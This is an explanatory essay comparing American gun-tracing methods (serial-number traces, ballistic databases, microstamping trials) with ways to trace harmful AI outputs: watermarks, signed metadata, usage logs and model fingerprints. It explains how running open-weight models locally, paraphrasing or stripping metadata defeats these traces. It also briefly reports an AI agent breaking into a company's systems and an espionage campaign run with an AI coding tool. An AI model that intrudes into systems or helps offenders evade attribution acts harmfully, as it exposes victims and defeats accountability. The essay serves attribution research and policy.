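# Tracing harmful AI outputs to their source: lessons from ballistic fingerprinting and microstamping

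## What must hold for a harmful output to be traced to someone?

Attribution means linking an output, such as an image, a message or a piece of code, to the source that produced it. The idea has a long history in gun policing. Since about 2000, several American states have tried to make guns easier to trace through databases of the marks they leave on ammunition and codes engraved on their firing pins. Lawmakers and AI companies have now turned to similar measures for AI: hidden signals in text and images, signed labels attached to files, and records of who used a service and for what.

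How well these measures work depends heavily on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and people reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found misuse of open-weight models in particular harder to prevent and trace, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists tools for tracing harmful models and their actions among the priorities for open-weight safety.

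### A cartridge case and a generated image

Suppose someone fires a semi-automatic pistol in a street and leaves with it. The pistol ejects a spent metal cartridge case after each shot, so police find a few cases but no gun. The cases have scratches and dents from the pistol's moving parts, but nothing on them directly identifies the pistol, its buyer or the shooter.

Offenders commonly make child sexual abuse images by downloading an image generator, adapting it, and running it on a home computer. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as showing realistic child sexual abuse. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open-source models run offline as "the tool of choice" for the people who make this material. Offenders on some dark-web forums warn each other that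 activity on cloud services could be traced to an individual, and some forums ban members who use those services. An analyst who finds one of these images has little besides the file, which may contain a note of the software and model that made it, though the offender can often remove that note. A fraudster who writes to victims with a downloaded language model leaves the wording of the messages and the phone number or account used to send them.

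### The five links

In both cases a trace needs five things to hold:

1. Something leaves a mark on the output.
2. The mark survives until an investigator has the output in hand.
3. Someone can read the mark.
4. A record ties the mark to a source, such as a gun, a model or an account.
5. Further evidence ties that source to the person responsible.

The cartridge case meets the first conditions on this list because the pistol marked it, metal keeps marks, and an examiner can study them under a microscope. But the examiner has no record to compare the marks with, and the trace stops, unless somebody has already stored a sample from the same pistol. The abuse image may not meet even the first condition, because it may have no mark.

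A trace succeeds only if all five links hold, so moderate weaknesses add up. If each link held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the trace would succeed about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). In practice, failures are not independent, because careless people tend to leave every link intact while careful people break several. A technique's average success rate can therefore be a poor guide to how well it will work against a determined offender.

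### How an ordinary gun trace runs

The standard American gun trace has all five links and works at a large scale. The Gun Control Act of 1968 created both the mark and the record. Makers and importers must put identifying markings on every gun, including a serial number on the frame or receiver (the gun's body). Licensed dealers must record every gun they take in or pass on.

*National Tracing Center* (2023) describes how the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which runs the only tracing centre in the United States, traces a gun. A police force recovers a gun and sends ATF its maker, model, calibre and serial number. ATF checks the description, since police initially misidentify about 30% of guns, and corrects most of the errors. It then searches its own data for a shortcut, such as an earlier trace of the same gun or a theft report. If it finds none, it asks the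 maker or importer which wholesaler received the gun, asks the wholesaler which dealer bought it, and asks the dealer for Form 4473, the sale form that names the buyer. Each business has 24 hours to reply. Dealers who close down must send their records to ATF, whose staff search them directly. ATF used these records in completing 53% of all requests from 2000 to 2021. It must ask other businesses one by one because Congress has barred it from spending money to centralise dealers' records.

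A gun trace normally ends at the first retail purchaser. In July 2022 a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, and left the rifle behind. According to ATF (2026), the trace led to its original purchaser, whom police had not yet identified, and they arrested him within hours. In that case the buyer was the shooter, but when a gun has since changed hands, for example by theft or private sale, the buyer's name only gives investigators a starting point.

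ATF processed nearly 655,000 requests in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Fact Sheet* on the centre. It completed 84% of the requests it received in 2021, but it counts a trace as complete once it has confirmed the maker or importer, even if it has not identified the buyer. In an October 2026 leaflet written to defend the centre's work, ATF says that roughly 75% of requests give police a lead they can use. Of about 1.7 million requests that ATF could not pursue between 2000 and 2021, half had invalid or inadequate markings, and about a quarter concerned guns made before the 1968 Act, when the law required neither the markings nor the records.

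All of this depends on having the gun, because the serial number is on the frame or receiver, not on the ammunition. If the shooter takes the gun away, police can't read the number. The National Academies' *Ballistic Imaging*, a study of proposals for a national database, says police can learn where a gun was sold only if they recover it and put it through a full trace.

Ballistic fingerprinting tries to identify a gun without recovering it, using the accidental marks it leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. Police could compare these marks with a reference database of samples test-fired when guns are made or sold. Microstamping engraves a code on the firing pin, which stamps it on the cartridge case with each shot, and police could then look up the code. Smoking Gun's *Why Does the Gun Industry Oppose Microstamping?*, an advocacy page in favour of the technology, compares this to looking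 up a car's number plate.

### Four levels of attribution

Tracing an AI output can mean establishing that some AI system produced it, that a particular model did, that a particular copy or account did, or that a particular person was behind it. A victim of fraud usually wants to identify the person, but most available techniques show only that AI was used, or which model, copy or account produced the output.

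A watermark is a hidden signal deliberately placed in an output for a detector to find. In text it usually works through word choice. Where several words would do equally well, a secret key influences which one the model picks, and a detector with the same key checks whether the pattern of choices fits. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced such a watermark in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the key can be used only to estimate how likely it is that Claude had a part in the text. A negative result does not show that a human wrote it, because it could have come from another company's model, which would use a different key or method. Anthropic also states that the mark identifies no person, organisation or chat, but this is a design choice. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026)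 that a provider could give each customer a separate key and find the customer by checking which key fits, and that nobody outside the company could tell it was doing so.

Provenance metadata is a record of a file's origin and edits that is attached to the file, usually with a cryptographic signature so that a reader can detect tampering. Anthropic adds a signed note of this kind to supported image files. The note records that Claude made or processed the file, but not who asked for it.

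A usage log is a service's record of which account sent which request and received which output, and when. It can identify the account, which the other techniques mostly cannot, but somebody has to find the right entry. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes why this is difficult for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to act on their own. The victim can see what the agent does but not which account is behind it, and the provider that can see the account cannot see what the agent does in the outside world. When an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, the attack traffic contained no standard way to identify OpenAI. The two companies made the connection only when they brought their separate investigations together.

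The table adds the model fingerprint, a trait, natural or planted, that lets an examiner recognise a model or its modified descendants.

| Technique | AI in general | Particular model | Particular copy or account | Particular person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Yes | Yes, with that model's key | Only with a separate key for each | No |
| Provenance metadata | Yes | If the signer names it | If the signer includes it | If the signer includes it |
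| Model fingerprint | Yes | Yes, or its family | Only if each copy has its own | No |
| Usage log | Yes | Yes | Yes, the account | Only with evidence of who used the account |

Reading a mark also carries a risk of error. A serial number is an exact string, but a text watermark gives a score, and whoever runs the detector must decide what score counts as a match. A test's false positive rate is the share of items from other sources that it wrongly attributes to a given source. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, report that their watermark for downloadable models catches at least 99% of marked text at a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a platform that scanned a million unmarked messages would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them. In 2024, OpenAI gave this problem of scale as one of its reasons for not releasing a text watermark it had built, as Nemecek and Chaudhary's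 team recount.

### Why a local model is the hard case

A person who runs a model on their own computer controls every step that could leave a mark. A program loads the downloaded weights and calculates how probable every possible next word is at each position in the text. Another piece of software then picks one of those words, adding any ordinary watermark as it does so. The user can run software that picks words without adding a watermark, which is why Bakshi and colleagues judge such watermarks unsuitable for open models. Image generators work differently, but the user's software still writes the finished file and need not attach any provenance metadata. No request goes to a provider, so no provider has a log. Chocron and colleagues therefore exclude agents that run entirely on their operator's own machines from the scope of their tracing method.

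A developer can try a weight-embedded watermark, which the model's own weights produce without separate software. Users can't switch it off just by changing settings, but they can still alter the weights.

Developers of open-weight models say little about provenance. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examined the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, along with several image and video generators that others had linked to deepfakes. None of the reports mentioned techniques for establishing a model's provenance. The paper cautions that developers may have used techniques they didn't report, but investigators can't learn about them from these reports.

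Companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI also run open-weight models on servers for paying customers, whose requests pass through an account just as they would with a closed model. Serious offenders also use hosted models, because the best ones are more capable than local models and users need no equipment of their own. Chocron and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly thirty targets. The offenders whom the IWF observes run models locally instead, partly to avoid being traced.

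### Where the comparison with guns is weak

Guns are physical and comparatively scarce. A factory makes each one, a licensed business usually sells it, and it can be in only one place at a time. A serial number is useful because it distinguishes one object from others of its type. Copies of a model, however, are identical and cost almost nothing to make. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. Anyone who has the file can pass it on, and the developer can't recall the copies. Even a perfect list of downloaders would not show whose copy produced a given message, because every unaltered copy would leave the same traces. A developer could in principle give each downloader a slightly different file, but if one person shared theirs, its traces would no longer identify a single user.

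Home-made guns are a closer parallel to AI outputs, because a person can download blueprints and print a firearm that has no serial number and has never passed through a dealer. But printing a gun is still a physical process, and 404 Media's *3D Printing Patterns Might Make Ghost Guns More Traceable Than We Thought* covers early studies suggesting that a printer may leave similar toolmarks on repeated prints, which could lead investigators to the machine. A text has no such physical contact with the computer that produced it.

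The comparison can also make AI cases look harder to trace than they are. A bullet goes straight from the gun to the victim, while a fraudulent message has to pass through a phone network or a platform, and the money has to reach a recipient. Investigators already follow platform records, infrastructure logs and payments to the people responsible, and Chocron and colleagues consider those methods sufficient for individual incidents. They worry about volume, because each case takes a separate investigation across several organisations and agents can cause incidents faster than people can reconstruct them.

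## Can a source be recognised from marks nobody put there on purpose?

Guns mark their ammunition because hard steel parts press and scrape against softer metal. The firing pin dents the primer, a small cap in the base of the cartridge that ignites the powder. The explosion drives the bullet forward and pushes the cartridge case back against the breech face, the steel wall behind it, which prints its texture on the base of the case. Spiral grooves in the barrel, called rifling, spin the bullet and scratch its sides.

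Many of these marks only narrow the search. Every pistol of one design has the same calibre and the same number and direction of grooves, which examiners call class characteristics. Guns from one production run can also share finer patterns, called subclass characteristics. To identify a single gun, an examiner relies on still smaller irregularities from manufacture and wear.

Nobody has settled whether those irregularities are unique to each gun. In 2008 a National Academies committee found that researchers had not yet fully demonstrated that the marks are unique or that they reproduce reliably from shot to shot. The committee accepted that a gun tends to leave similar marks on different cartridge cases, and it declined to judge firearms examination as a whole. AFTE (2008), the examiners' professional association, responded to specific concerns that the study raised.

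### From photograph to candidate list

The idea of keeping a sample from every new gun is old. Hatcher, who wrote one of the field's founding texts in 1935, described a federal bill that would have made manufacturers fire and keep a bullet from each pistol and revolver. He thought it unworkable because, even if only 1,000 guns of one calibre were made in a year, searching their bullets for a match could take four or five years. An examiner would have about 5,000 grooves to compare, at up to an hour each, and could look into a comparison microscope for no more than about three hours a day.

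Computers began to remove this obstacle in the late 1980s. The American system, IBIS, takes a greyscale photograph of a bullet or cartridge case and reduces it to a mathematical signature. It then ranks the signatures on file by their similarity to the new one. An examiner looks through the highest-ranked pairs on screen, asks for the physical items in any promising pair, and compares them under a microscope.

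An examiner has to check the candidates because a high rank means only that two images are more alike than the other pairs. In 1997 Masson, who worked with the system at ATF, noticed that as the file of 9mm samples grew, cartridge cases from guns known to be different kept appearing near the top of the list. Some were hard to rule out even under the microscope. The National Academies therefore treat imaging as a search tool and leave verification to an examiner. Examiners also make mistakes, so a match they confirm still has to be weighed as evidence.

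### What the 2008 study asked and tested

Maryland and New York began building reference databases of new handguns in 2000 and 2001. California's Department of Justice studied the idea and judged it infeasible in 2001. But after the sniper shootings around Washington, D.C., in October 2002, legislators in several other states and in Congress proposed similar databases. In 2004 the research arm of the US Department of Justice asked the National Academies whether a national database would work.

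The committee assumed a larger version of New York's database. It would hold cartridge cases rather than bullets, because recovering an undamaged bullet means firing into a water tank one shot at a time. It would cover handguns, adding 1 to 2 million a year. A search would lead police to the shop that sold the gun, not directly to the buyer.

In *Feasibility of a National Reference Ballistic Image Database*, a chapter of its study, the National Academies committee estimated that about 84 operators could enter a million guns a year and that ordinary computers could run the searches. But it doubted whether a search would put the right gun near the top of the list.

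The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested this with some cartridge cases from an earlier study and a new set, test-fired to the committee's design with several brands of ammunition. It also measured the marks in three dimensions to see whether this worked better than the flat photographs then in use. The new set had 108 cases, each with eight others from the same gun. In the best results, which used breech-face marks alone, the system placed all eight in the top ten for 101 of the cases, and seven of the eight for the rest.

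But this search covered only about a hundred cases. To predict the results for a large file, the committee needed *p*, the probability that a case from a wrong gun scores higher than the case from the right gun. If a file holds *N* wrong guns and the comparisons are independent, about *N* × *p* of them will outrank the right one. For the right gun to appear in the top ten 99% of the time, *p* must be no more than about 4/*N*. For a 90% chance, *p* can be as high as about 6.2/*N*.

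Most of the marks failed this test even in small files. The committee calculated that, with only 100 guns on file, firing-pin marks from the new set would put the right gun in the top ten 56% of the time, and marks from the older set less than half the time. Breech-face marks from the new set did far better, but their forecast depended heavily on how the committee pooled the data. For a file of 100,000 guns, one way of pooling gave about 90% success, while another gave a *p* more than 30 times too large.

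### Why a bigger file can be worse

The right gun is harder to find in a larger file, even if the matching is equally accurate. Suppose 1 in 10,000 wrong guns scores above the right one. A file of 20,000 guns would then contain about 2 such guns, and a file of a million about 100. An examiner who checks the ten best candidates would almost always see the right gun in the smaller file and almost never in the larger one. For the examiner to have a 99% chance of seeing it in the larger file, that rate would have to fall to about 1 in 250,000.

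Police could restrict a search to guns of the right calibre and firing-pin shape, which the committee supposed might cut the file to a twentieth of its size. In the example, that would leave 50,000 guns and 5 false candidates. But these filters discard the guns that are easiest to tell apart. The remaining guns share a design and often a production line, so the rate of false candidates among them is likely to be higher. The committee called the comparison of guns of the same type the "make-or-break case".

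It modelled that case with a file of 100,000 guns of one type, in which the right gun's average score was four standard deviations above the average for wrong guns. If the right gun always scored the same, an examiner would need to check 8 candidates to have a 99% chance of including it. If its score varied as much as the wrong guns' scores, the examiner would need to check 3,255, and the number of candidates to check would grow almost in proportion to the size of the file.

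Ammunition is one reason marks from the same gun may vary, because the gun can mark different brands differently. A reference database holds a sample fired with the manufacturer's choice of ammunition, and the shooter may use another brand. Storing samples from several brands would help but would cost more. Critics often point out that criminals could also change the marks deliberately, by replacing a firing pin or filing the breech face. The committee gave more weight to ammunition because a shooter can defeat the search by accident, simply by using a different brand.

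Other gaps would remain even if the matching were perfect:

- The database would not contain the guns already in circulation. Americans bought roughly 2 million second-hand guns a year, according to an estimate from 1996 that the committee cites.
- Revolvers keep their spent cases until someone empties them, so they usually leave none at the scene. In Maryland's early years, a Smith & Wesson .38 revolver was the gun that police traced most often.
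- The sample may come from the wrong gun. Police in Scottsdale, Arizona, test-fired 15 new Glock pistols and compared the results with the two cases supplied in each box. Both supplied cases matched for only 2 of the pistols. For 11, neither case appeared to have come from the pistol in the box.

The Scottsdale result is the most worrying of the three for anyone designing a register. Even a search that worked perfectly could send police to the wrong shop, and no improvement in imaging would fix that.

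The committee concluded that a national reference database was "not advisable at this time" because the imaging of 2008 could not distinguish similar guns well enough. It did not object on the basis of size alone, since the same argument would count against the crime-evidence files that police already use. Better imaging could weaken the committee's objection, but it would not help with revolvers, older guns or mixed-up samples. The committee still wanted the state databases to continue as testbeds for research.

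### New York's database

New York called its database CoBIS, the Combined Ballistic Identification System. From March 2001, manufacturers had to pack a test-fired cartridge case with each new handgun, and the state police stored an image of it when the gun was sold. The Maryland State Police's *Maryland Shell-Casing Reference Database* (2014), which reviews other states' experience, lists 380,833 samples for New York, a backlog of 183,002 and only two hits in 11 years. New York repealed the law in 2012.

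Even those two hits may not have solved any crimes. *Cuomo Ruffles NY Anti-gunners Urging Shutdown of CoBIS* (Tartaro, 2012), an article in a gun-rights magazine, quotes a spokesman for the governor's budget office, who said there had been "only a few matches" and that no associated crimes had been solved.

Estimates of the cost of New York's ballistics database vary. *NY Ballistic Database Firing Blanks?*, Hill's Associated Press report from the system's early years, puts it at $1.5 million a year. Nozzolio, the state senator who sponsored a repeal bill, put it at $4 million a year in *State Senate Enacts Senator Nozzolio’s Legislation to Discontinue Expensive, Ineffective Ballistics Database* (2011). Critics whom Tartaro cites gave a total of over $44 million, about 11 years at Nozzolio's figure. None of these is an audited total, but by any of them New York paid millions of dollars for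 each hit.

The reason CoBIS failed is less clear. Police hardly used it. Hill counted 203 searches in a little over three years, none successful, when the file held more than 53,000 guns. Investigators in Buffalo or Watertown had to take their evidence to Albany, because federal rules kept data on new guns out of the national network. Supporters also argued that new guns can take years to reach criminals. The National Academies agreed that the lack of searches was a major reason for the low number of hits in both states, and mentioned one Maryland hit that led to a conviction. So New York's record shows that its programme failed, but it is weaker evidence of how well the matching would have worked with regular use.

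The governor's 2012 budget proposed to drop CoBIS and put $200,000 of the savings into local and state use of the federal system, according to the New York State Assembly's *Public Protection & General Government* (2012).

### Why the crime-evidence database does better

That federal system is the National Integrated Ballistic Information Network (NIBIN), which ATF set up in 1997. It uses the same kind of imaging, but police enter cartridge cases found at crime scenes and test shots from guns they have recovered. The network holds nothing from the manufacture, import or sale of guns.

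ATF reports that 418 NIBIN sites entered 623,142 pieces of evidence in fiscal year 2025 and generated 193,269 leads. The R Street Institute, a think tank, reports more than 217,000 leads for the year before. NIBIN now holds about 7.7 million items and has produced nearly 1.27 million leads since it began.

ATF's totals count leads, which are possible links that a trained technician has seen in the images. A lead becomes a hit only if an examiner confirms it on the physical evidence, so the totals don't show how many links were correct or how many led to an arrest. They also can't be compared directly with New York's two hits, but the gap is so large that differences in counting are unlikely to explain it.

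The main reason is probably which guns each database covers. Most new handguns will never be used in a crime, so nearly all entries in a reference database will never help solve one. A gun that someone has already fired at a crime scene is much more likely to turn up again, because offenders reuse guns and pass them on. NIBIN also normally compares new evidence with entries from the same region first, which keeps the list of candidates shorter.

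NIBIN can show that the same gun was probably fired in two shootings, even if police have never seen the gun, but it can't identify who bought the gun, which is what reference databases were built to do. The link may help police solve one shooting if the other has a witness, a suspect or a recovered weapon. Otherwise, police know only that the two unsolved shootings are probably connected.

### Accidental marks in AI outputs

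AI models can leave accidental marks too. Developers train them on different data and reward different habits, so one model may use certain words, sentence lengths or layouts more often than another. Image generators build pictures through fixed sequences of calculations, which can leave faint regular patterns in the pixels. These traces are called natural model fingerprints. Using them to identify the model behind an output that has no watermark is called passive attribution.

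For text, the usual approach is to collect many samples from each candidate model and train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell them apart. The classifier scores each candidate as the source of a new text and picks the one with the highest score. With open-weight models, an examiner can instead run the text through each model's weights, calculate how probable each word was at its position, and see which model fits best.

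New York needed a sample from every handgun and depended on manufacturers to supply the right one. Open-weight models are easier to identify in this respect, because anyone can download one and produce as many samples as they like. But the examiner does not know the offender's prompt or settings, which alter the output much as a change of ammunition alters the marks on a cartridge case.

A classifier's accuracy figure means little without the number of models in the test and some account of what happens when the real source is not among them. Suppose a classifier picks the right model out of five 95% of the time. If a sixth model wrote the message, the classifier will be wrong every time, because it can only name one of the five. A designer can add a "none of these" answer, but the classifier will then miss some true matches.

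Open-weight models make the missing source a common problem. Anyone can fine-tune one, which means training it further on their own examples, and need not publish the result. Like a gun sold before the database opened, the new version is not on file, though it may still resemble its parent closely enough for an examiner to recognise the family. Adding every published variant to the file would still leave out the unpublished ones, and it would bring back the problem of false candidates. A test that wrongly accepts 1 unrelated model in 100 will produce a false match in about 5% of searches against five models, and about 100 false matches in every search against 10,000 models and variants.

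A fraudster can also weaken these marks by asking a second model to paraphrase a message, because many of the words will then come from the second model. The order of points and the choice of details may survive, but they are weaker clues because the prompt shapes them too. Resizing or compressing an image can disturb the patterns in its pixels. People do these things for ordinary reasons, so the marks can disappear without any attempt to hide them. The loss of accuracy depends on the classifier, the models and the kind of rewriting, so a result for one combination may not hold for another.

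Even a correct attribution identifies only the model, not the copy that was used, and this hardly narrows the list of suspects if the model is a popular open-weight one. Passive attribution is more useful for ruling out sources. If a message clearly did not come from a particular company's hosted model, investigators do not need to request that company's logs.

NIBIN's record suggests that linking incidents to each other is a more promising use. If a group fine-tuned a model for fraud and kept it private, the group's messages might share traces that no public model produces. An investigator who noticed them could connect complaints from victims in different countries without knowing what the model was. The rarer the model, the stronger the evidence of a link would be. Traces of the same popular model in two messages would be almost no evidence of a connection, since thousands of unrelated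 people could have produced them. To identify the sender of linked messages, police would still need a payment, an account or a seized computer with the model on it.

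## How well does microstamping work, and how easily is it defeated?

A reference database works poorly when many guns leave similar marks. Microstamping avoids this problem because each gun's mark is a unique code. An examiner who can read the whole code can look it up and identify a single gun, however many guns the register holds. But the code has to be legible on the cartridge case, and the gun's owner must not have tampered with it.

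### How the code gets onto the case

Engineers Todd Lizotte and Orest Ohar developed microstamping in the 1990s from methods for marking electronic parts. An ultraviolet laser engraves characters on the tip of a gun's firing pin, which is typically about 0.075 inches (1.9 mm) across. Each shot presses the characters into the primer. They are invisible to the naked eye but show up at about 20 times magnification.

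The tip of a firing pin has no room for a gun's make, model and serial number, so Lizotte's company engraves a short code, usually eight characters in two rows of four. A database would link each code to one gun. A gear code, which is a ring of notches like the teeth of a gear, surrounds the characters and repeats the same information. If some characters fail to transfer, an examiner could in principle recover them from the notches. Some pins also have a radial bar code, a set of lines along the side of the tip, in case someone damages the face.

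An examiner reads a cartridge case under an ordinary stereomicroscope, using a polarising filter to cut glare, and writes down each clear character. Someone also has to translate the gear code's pattern of notches back into characters, using software that Lizotte's company owns.

### Fourteen engraved firing pins

*What Micro Serialized Firing Pins Can Add to Firearm Identification* (Howitt, Tulleners and Beddow, 2008) tested microstamping on an unusually wide range of guns. The California Highway Patrol put six engraved firing pins into new Smith & Wesson pistols and issued the pistols to cadets, who each fired about 2,500 rounds in training. The researchers, at the University of California, Davis, fitted eight more pins to guns of different types and fired several brands of ammunition through each. They counted a character only if it was fully legible.

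| Gun | Cases examined | Characters legible, average | Gear code legible, average | Cases with more than one strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMT .380 pistol | 700 | 95% | 94% | 32% |
| Sig Sauer .40 pistol | 1,000 | 94% | 88% | 11% |
| Smith & Wesson .40 pistols (six) | 102 | 90% | Not engraved | At least 12% |
| Seecamp .25 pistol | 394 | 78% | 58% | 90% |
| Colt 1911 .45 pistol | 750 | 76% | 90% | 61% |
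| Ruger .22 rimfire pistol | 250 | 16% | Not engraved | 31% |
| Colt AR-15 rifle | 760 | 88% | 100% | 10% |
| Mossberg shotgun | 852 | 50% | 67% | 20% |
| Norinco AK-type rifle | About 600 | 41% | 52% | 100% |

Most of the failures came from how the guns work. In some guns, the firing pin bounces and hits the primer again in a slightly different place, printing one set of characters over another. Some cartridge cases from the Seecamp appeared to have rows of five or six characters, although its pin had rows of four. In other guns, the case starts to leave before the pin has fully withdrawn, so the pin drags across the impression and smears it. A light strike may not press the characters in deeply enough.

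The .22 pistol did worst because it is a rimfire gun. Its pin hits the hard brass rim of the case instead of a soft primer in the middle, and at most five of the eight characters could touch the rim. The supplier had also machined the first character off the pin by mistake, and told the researchers it had not yet perfected the method for rimfire guns. After 250 rounds the characters were too worn to measure.

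Ammunition also affected the results, as it does with reference databases. Success rates differed by brand, and a brand's rate was usually the same when the researchers retested it several hundred rounds later. In the AMT pistol, two brands reduced the share of legible characters by about ten percentage points. Some manufacturers stamp their own letter into the primer, which interfered with the code.

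Wear was less of a problem in the police pistols. After about 2,500 rounds, which the researchers considered a fair approximation of most semi-automatic pistols' lifetime, the edges of the characters had softened but most kept their shape. On one pin, two characters had flattened, which also made neighbouring characters illegible. The 90% average for these pistols is weaker evidence of durability than it looks, because the researchers collected only 17 cases from each pistol, and ten of those were the first ten it fired. In the shotgun, for which they kept every case, wear reduced the share of legible characters from 98% in the first fifty shots to 16% in the last fifty.

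Howitt and colleagues concluded that microstamping worked in some guns but that California should not yet require it in all new semi-automatic pistols. More than 2,000 makes and models were on sale there, and the team had tested only a handful. It had not tested a Glock, whose firing pin has a substantially different shape.

### Why the published success rates look so far apart

Other researchers counted complete codes instead of individual characters. In 2006 George Krivosta, a firearms examiner at the Suffolk County crime laboratory in New York, could read all eight characters on 54 of 100 cases. This is compatible with the 90% that Howitt's team got from the police pistols, although it sounds much worse, because one unreadable character is enough to make a code incomplete. Opponents still use Krivosta's result, for example in the gun press article *Federal Review Finds Microstamping Technology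 Isn’t Reliable*, from Pew Pew Tactical.

If each of the eight characters transfers independently with probability *p*, all eight transfer with probability *p*⁸. At 90% per character, that is about 43%. Krivosta's 54% would correspond to about 93% per character, which is close to what Howitt's team found in its better pistols.

Chumbley, Kreiser and colleagues (2012), in *Clarity of Microstamped Identifiers as a Function of Primer Hardness*, reported the best results. They fired 1,000 rounds, 100 from each of ten brands, through each of three 9mm pistols. Excluding lacquered ammunition, they could read the full code on 98.1% of 900 cases from a Sig Sauer, 94.2% from a Taurus and 73.7% from a Hi-Point. Their code had six characters instead of eight, and they had optimised the engraved pin for each gun. A shorter code allows larger characters and has fewer to lose. If each character transfers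 95% of the time, a full six-character code transfers 74% of the time and a full eight-character code 66%.

Lizotte and Ohar, who stood to gain from a good result, co-wrote the paper. Their five co-authors were four Iowa State University researchers and a retired member of the Illinois State Police, and a peer-reviewed journal published the work. NSSF, the gun industry's trade association, quotes the paper's statement that "legitimate questions exist" about the technique, its cost and its database, and presents this as proof that microstamping does not work. The paper does raise those questions, but its results above 90% for two of the three pistols are hard to reconcile with NSSF's conclusion.

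New Jersey's test was far smaller. According to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Microstamping Viability Report* (2024), state staff fired one Colt .45 pistol in August 2023. The pistol came from Lizotte's firm, TACLABS, and Lizotte said it had already fired more than 1,800 rounds. The staff used three kinds of ammunition, collected 50 cases and examined ten: the first, the last, three from rapid fire and five others chosen at random. Only one case showed all eight characters, and four cases showed only four characters. The gear code was complete on eight of the ten cases.

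The test used one handgun, not the ten that Pew Pew Tactical describes, and the website's 90% failure rate treats a case with seven legible characters as if it had none. New Jersey's favourable view also has a weakness, because it relies heavily on the gear code. The state's examiners estimated by eye how much of the ring was visible, but they did not have Lizotte's software at the test site to turn the notches into characters. They also knew the code in advance. New Jersey still certified the technology as viable because its standard required a mark that police could readily link to a gun, not a complete set of characters.

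All three rapid-fire cases in New Jersey had only four legible characters. Three cases are too few to establish that rapid fire harms the impression, but people often fire quickly in real shootings, so this is worth testing properly.

California's Department of Justice held a demonstration of microstamping in 2025 and on 18 July declared the technology viable. The department relied on largely the same studies as other reviewers, so its finding adds little to the evidence on how often codes transfer.

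### Combining several cases

Police often find more than one cartridge case at a crime scene. In Smoking Gun's interview *Microstamping Inventor*, Lizotte says the average is four and argues that examiners can piece the code together from them.

In theory, recovering three cartridge cases instead of one makes it much more likely that the full eight-character code can be read. If each character has a 90% chance of transferring to a case, the chance that a given character fails on all three is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. The chance that all eight characters appear at least once is then 0.999⁸, or about 99%, compared with 43% for a single case.

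But that calculation assumes that failures are independent. In practice, the same characters tend to fail repeatedly because they are worn flat, are filled with residue, or sit on a part of the pin that strikes lightly. In New Jersey, the letter A was legible on all ten cases and C on only three. If a shooter keeps using one brand of ammunition, any problems that brand causes will also recur.

New Jersey published its results character by character, so the error from assuming that failures are independent can be calculated. Its examiners could read 56 of the 80 characters on the ten cartridge cases, or 70%. If failures were independent, three cases would give the full code about 80% of the time. In fact, only 73 of the 120 possible sets of three cases, or 61%, include a legible copy of every character. For four cases, the same assumption gives 94%, but the real figure is 80%. Combining cases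 still helps a great deal, since a single case gave the full code only one time in ten.

In *Examination of Microstamped Cartridges*, Grieve, Chumbley and colleagues (2013) took each pistol's lowest-graded group of ten shots from the 2012 tests and recovered the complete code every time by combining characters and gear code across the ten cases. Lizotte and Ohar were again co-authors. Ten cases is a lot to work with, however, and the gear code was less useful than its designers intended. It sometimes contained errors, the Taurus transferred little of it, and the Hi-Point's could confirm at most the first three characters.

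Examining the cases under a scanning electron microscope helped more than the gear code did, but in *Gear Code Extraction from Microstamped Cartridges* (2013), the same researchers still could not fully read every case. Crime laboratories would also struggle to use this method. Howitt and colleagues point out that most laboratories keep their electron microscope for finding gunshot residue on suspects' hands, and that a fired cartridge case would contaminate it.

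An examiner can safely combine marks from several cartridge cases only if the same gun fired them all. If two guns were fired, combining their marks could produce a code that belongs to neither. The examiner would first have to sort the cases by gun, probably using the accidental marks that ordinary ballistic comparison uses.

### Partial and misread codes

Proponents respond to the low figures for complete codes by saying that a partial code still narrows the search. How much it narrows the search depends on how the codes are assigned, but the reduction can be surprisingly large.

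Suppose a register holds ten million guns, each with a random eight-character code drawn from 36 letters and digits. About 2.8 trillion codes are possible, so nearly all are unused. If an examiner can read six characters, the chance that any other gun on the register matches them is about 1 in 200. With four characters, about six other guns would match. All ten of New Jersey's cases had at least four legible characters, so under this scheme police would have had at most a short list of guns to check for each.

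Lizotte says that his system uses random codes, but the pins at UC Davis had sequential ones. The codes on the six Smith & Wesson pins all began with SW10 and ended with a number from 1234 to 1239, so an examiner who missed the last digit could not have told the pistols apart. A register that used such codes would also waste characters on the maker's name, which police can often infer from the cartridge case.

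Random codes also help with a more dangerous problem, misread characters. On the Norinco rifle, a worn D came to look like a 0 or an O. If codes run in sequence, one wrong digit leads police to another real gun. If codes are random and an examiner has all eight characters, a misreading would match a registered gun only about once in 280,000 times. Otherwise the search would find nothing, and the examiner would know to look again. This safeguard disappears when the code is incomplete. An examiner with four characters, one of them wrong, would still get a list of about six guns, and the right one would not be on it.

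Researchers know little about how often examiners misread codes. Howitt and colleagues gave 16 cases to two people who had not seen the codes and asked them to count the characters, gear notches and bars they could make out. These two readers and the original researcher all agreed on only 9 of the 48 counts, and on 14 they gave three different numbers. The researchers deliberately chose cases of varying quality, so agreement on typical cases might be better. The exercise tested only how much each person thought was legible, and nobody checked whether they had read the characters correctly.

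### NIST's letter to Congress

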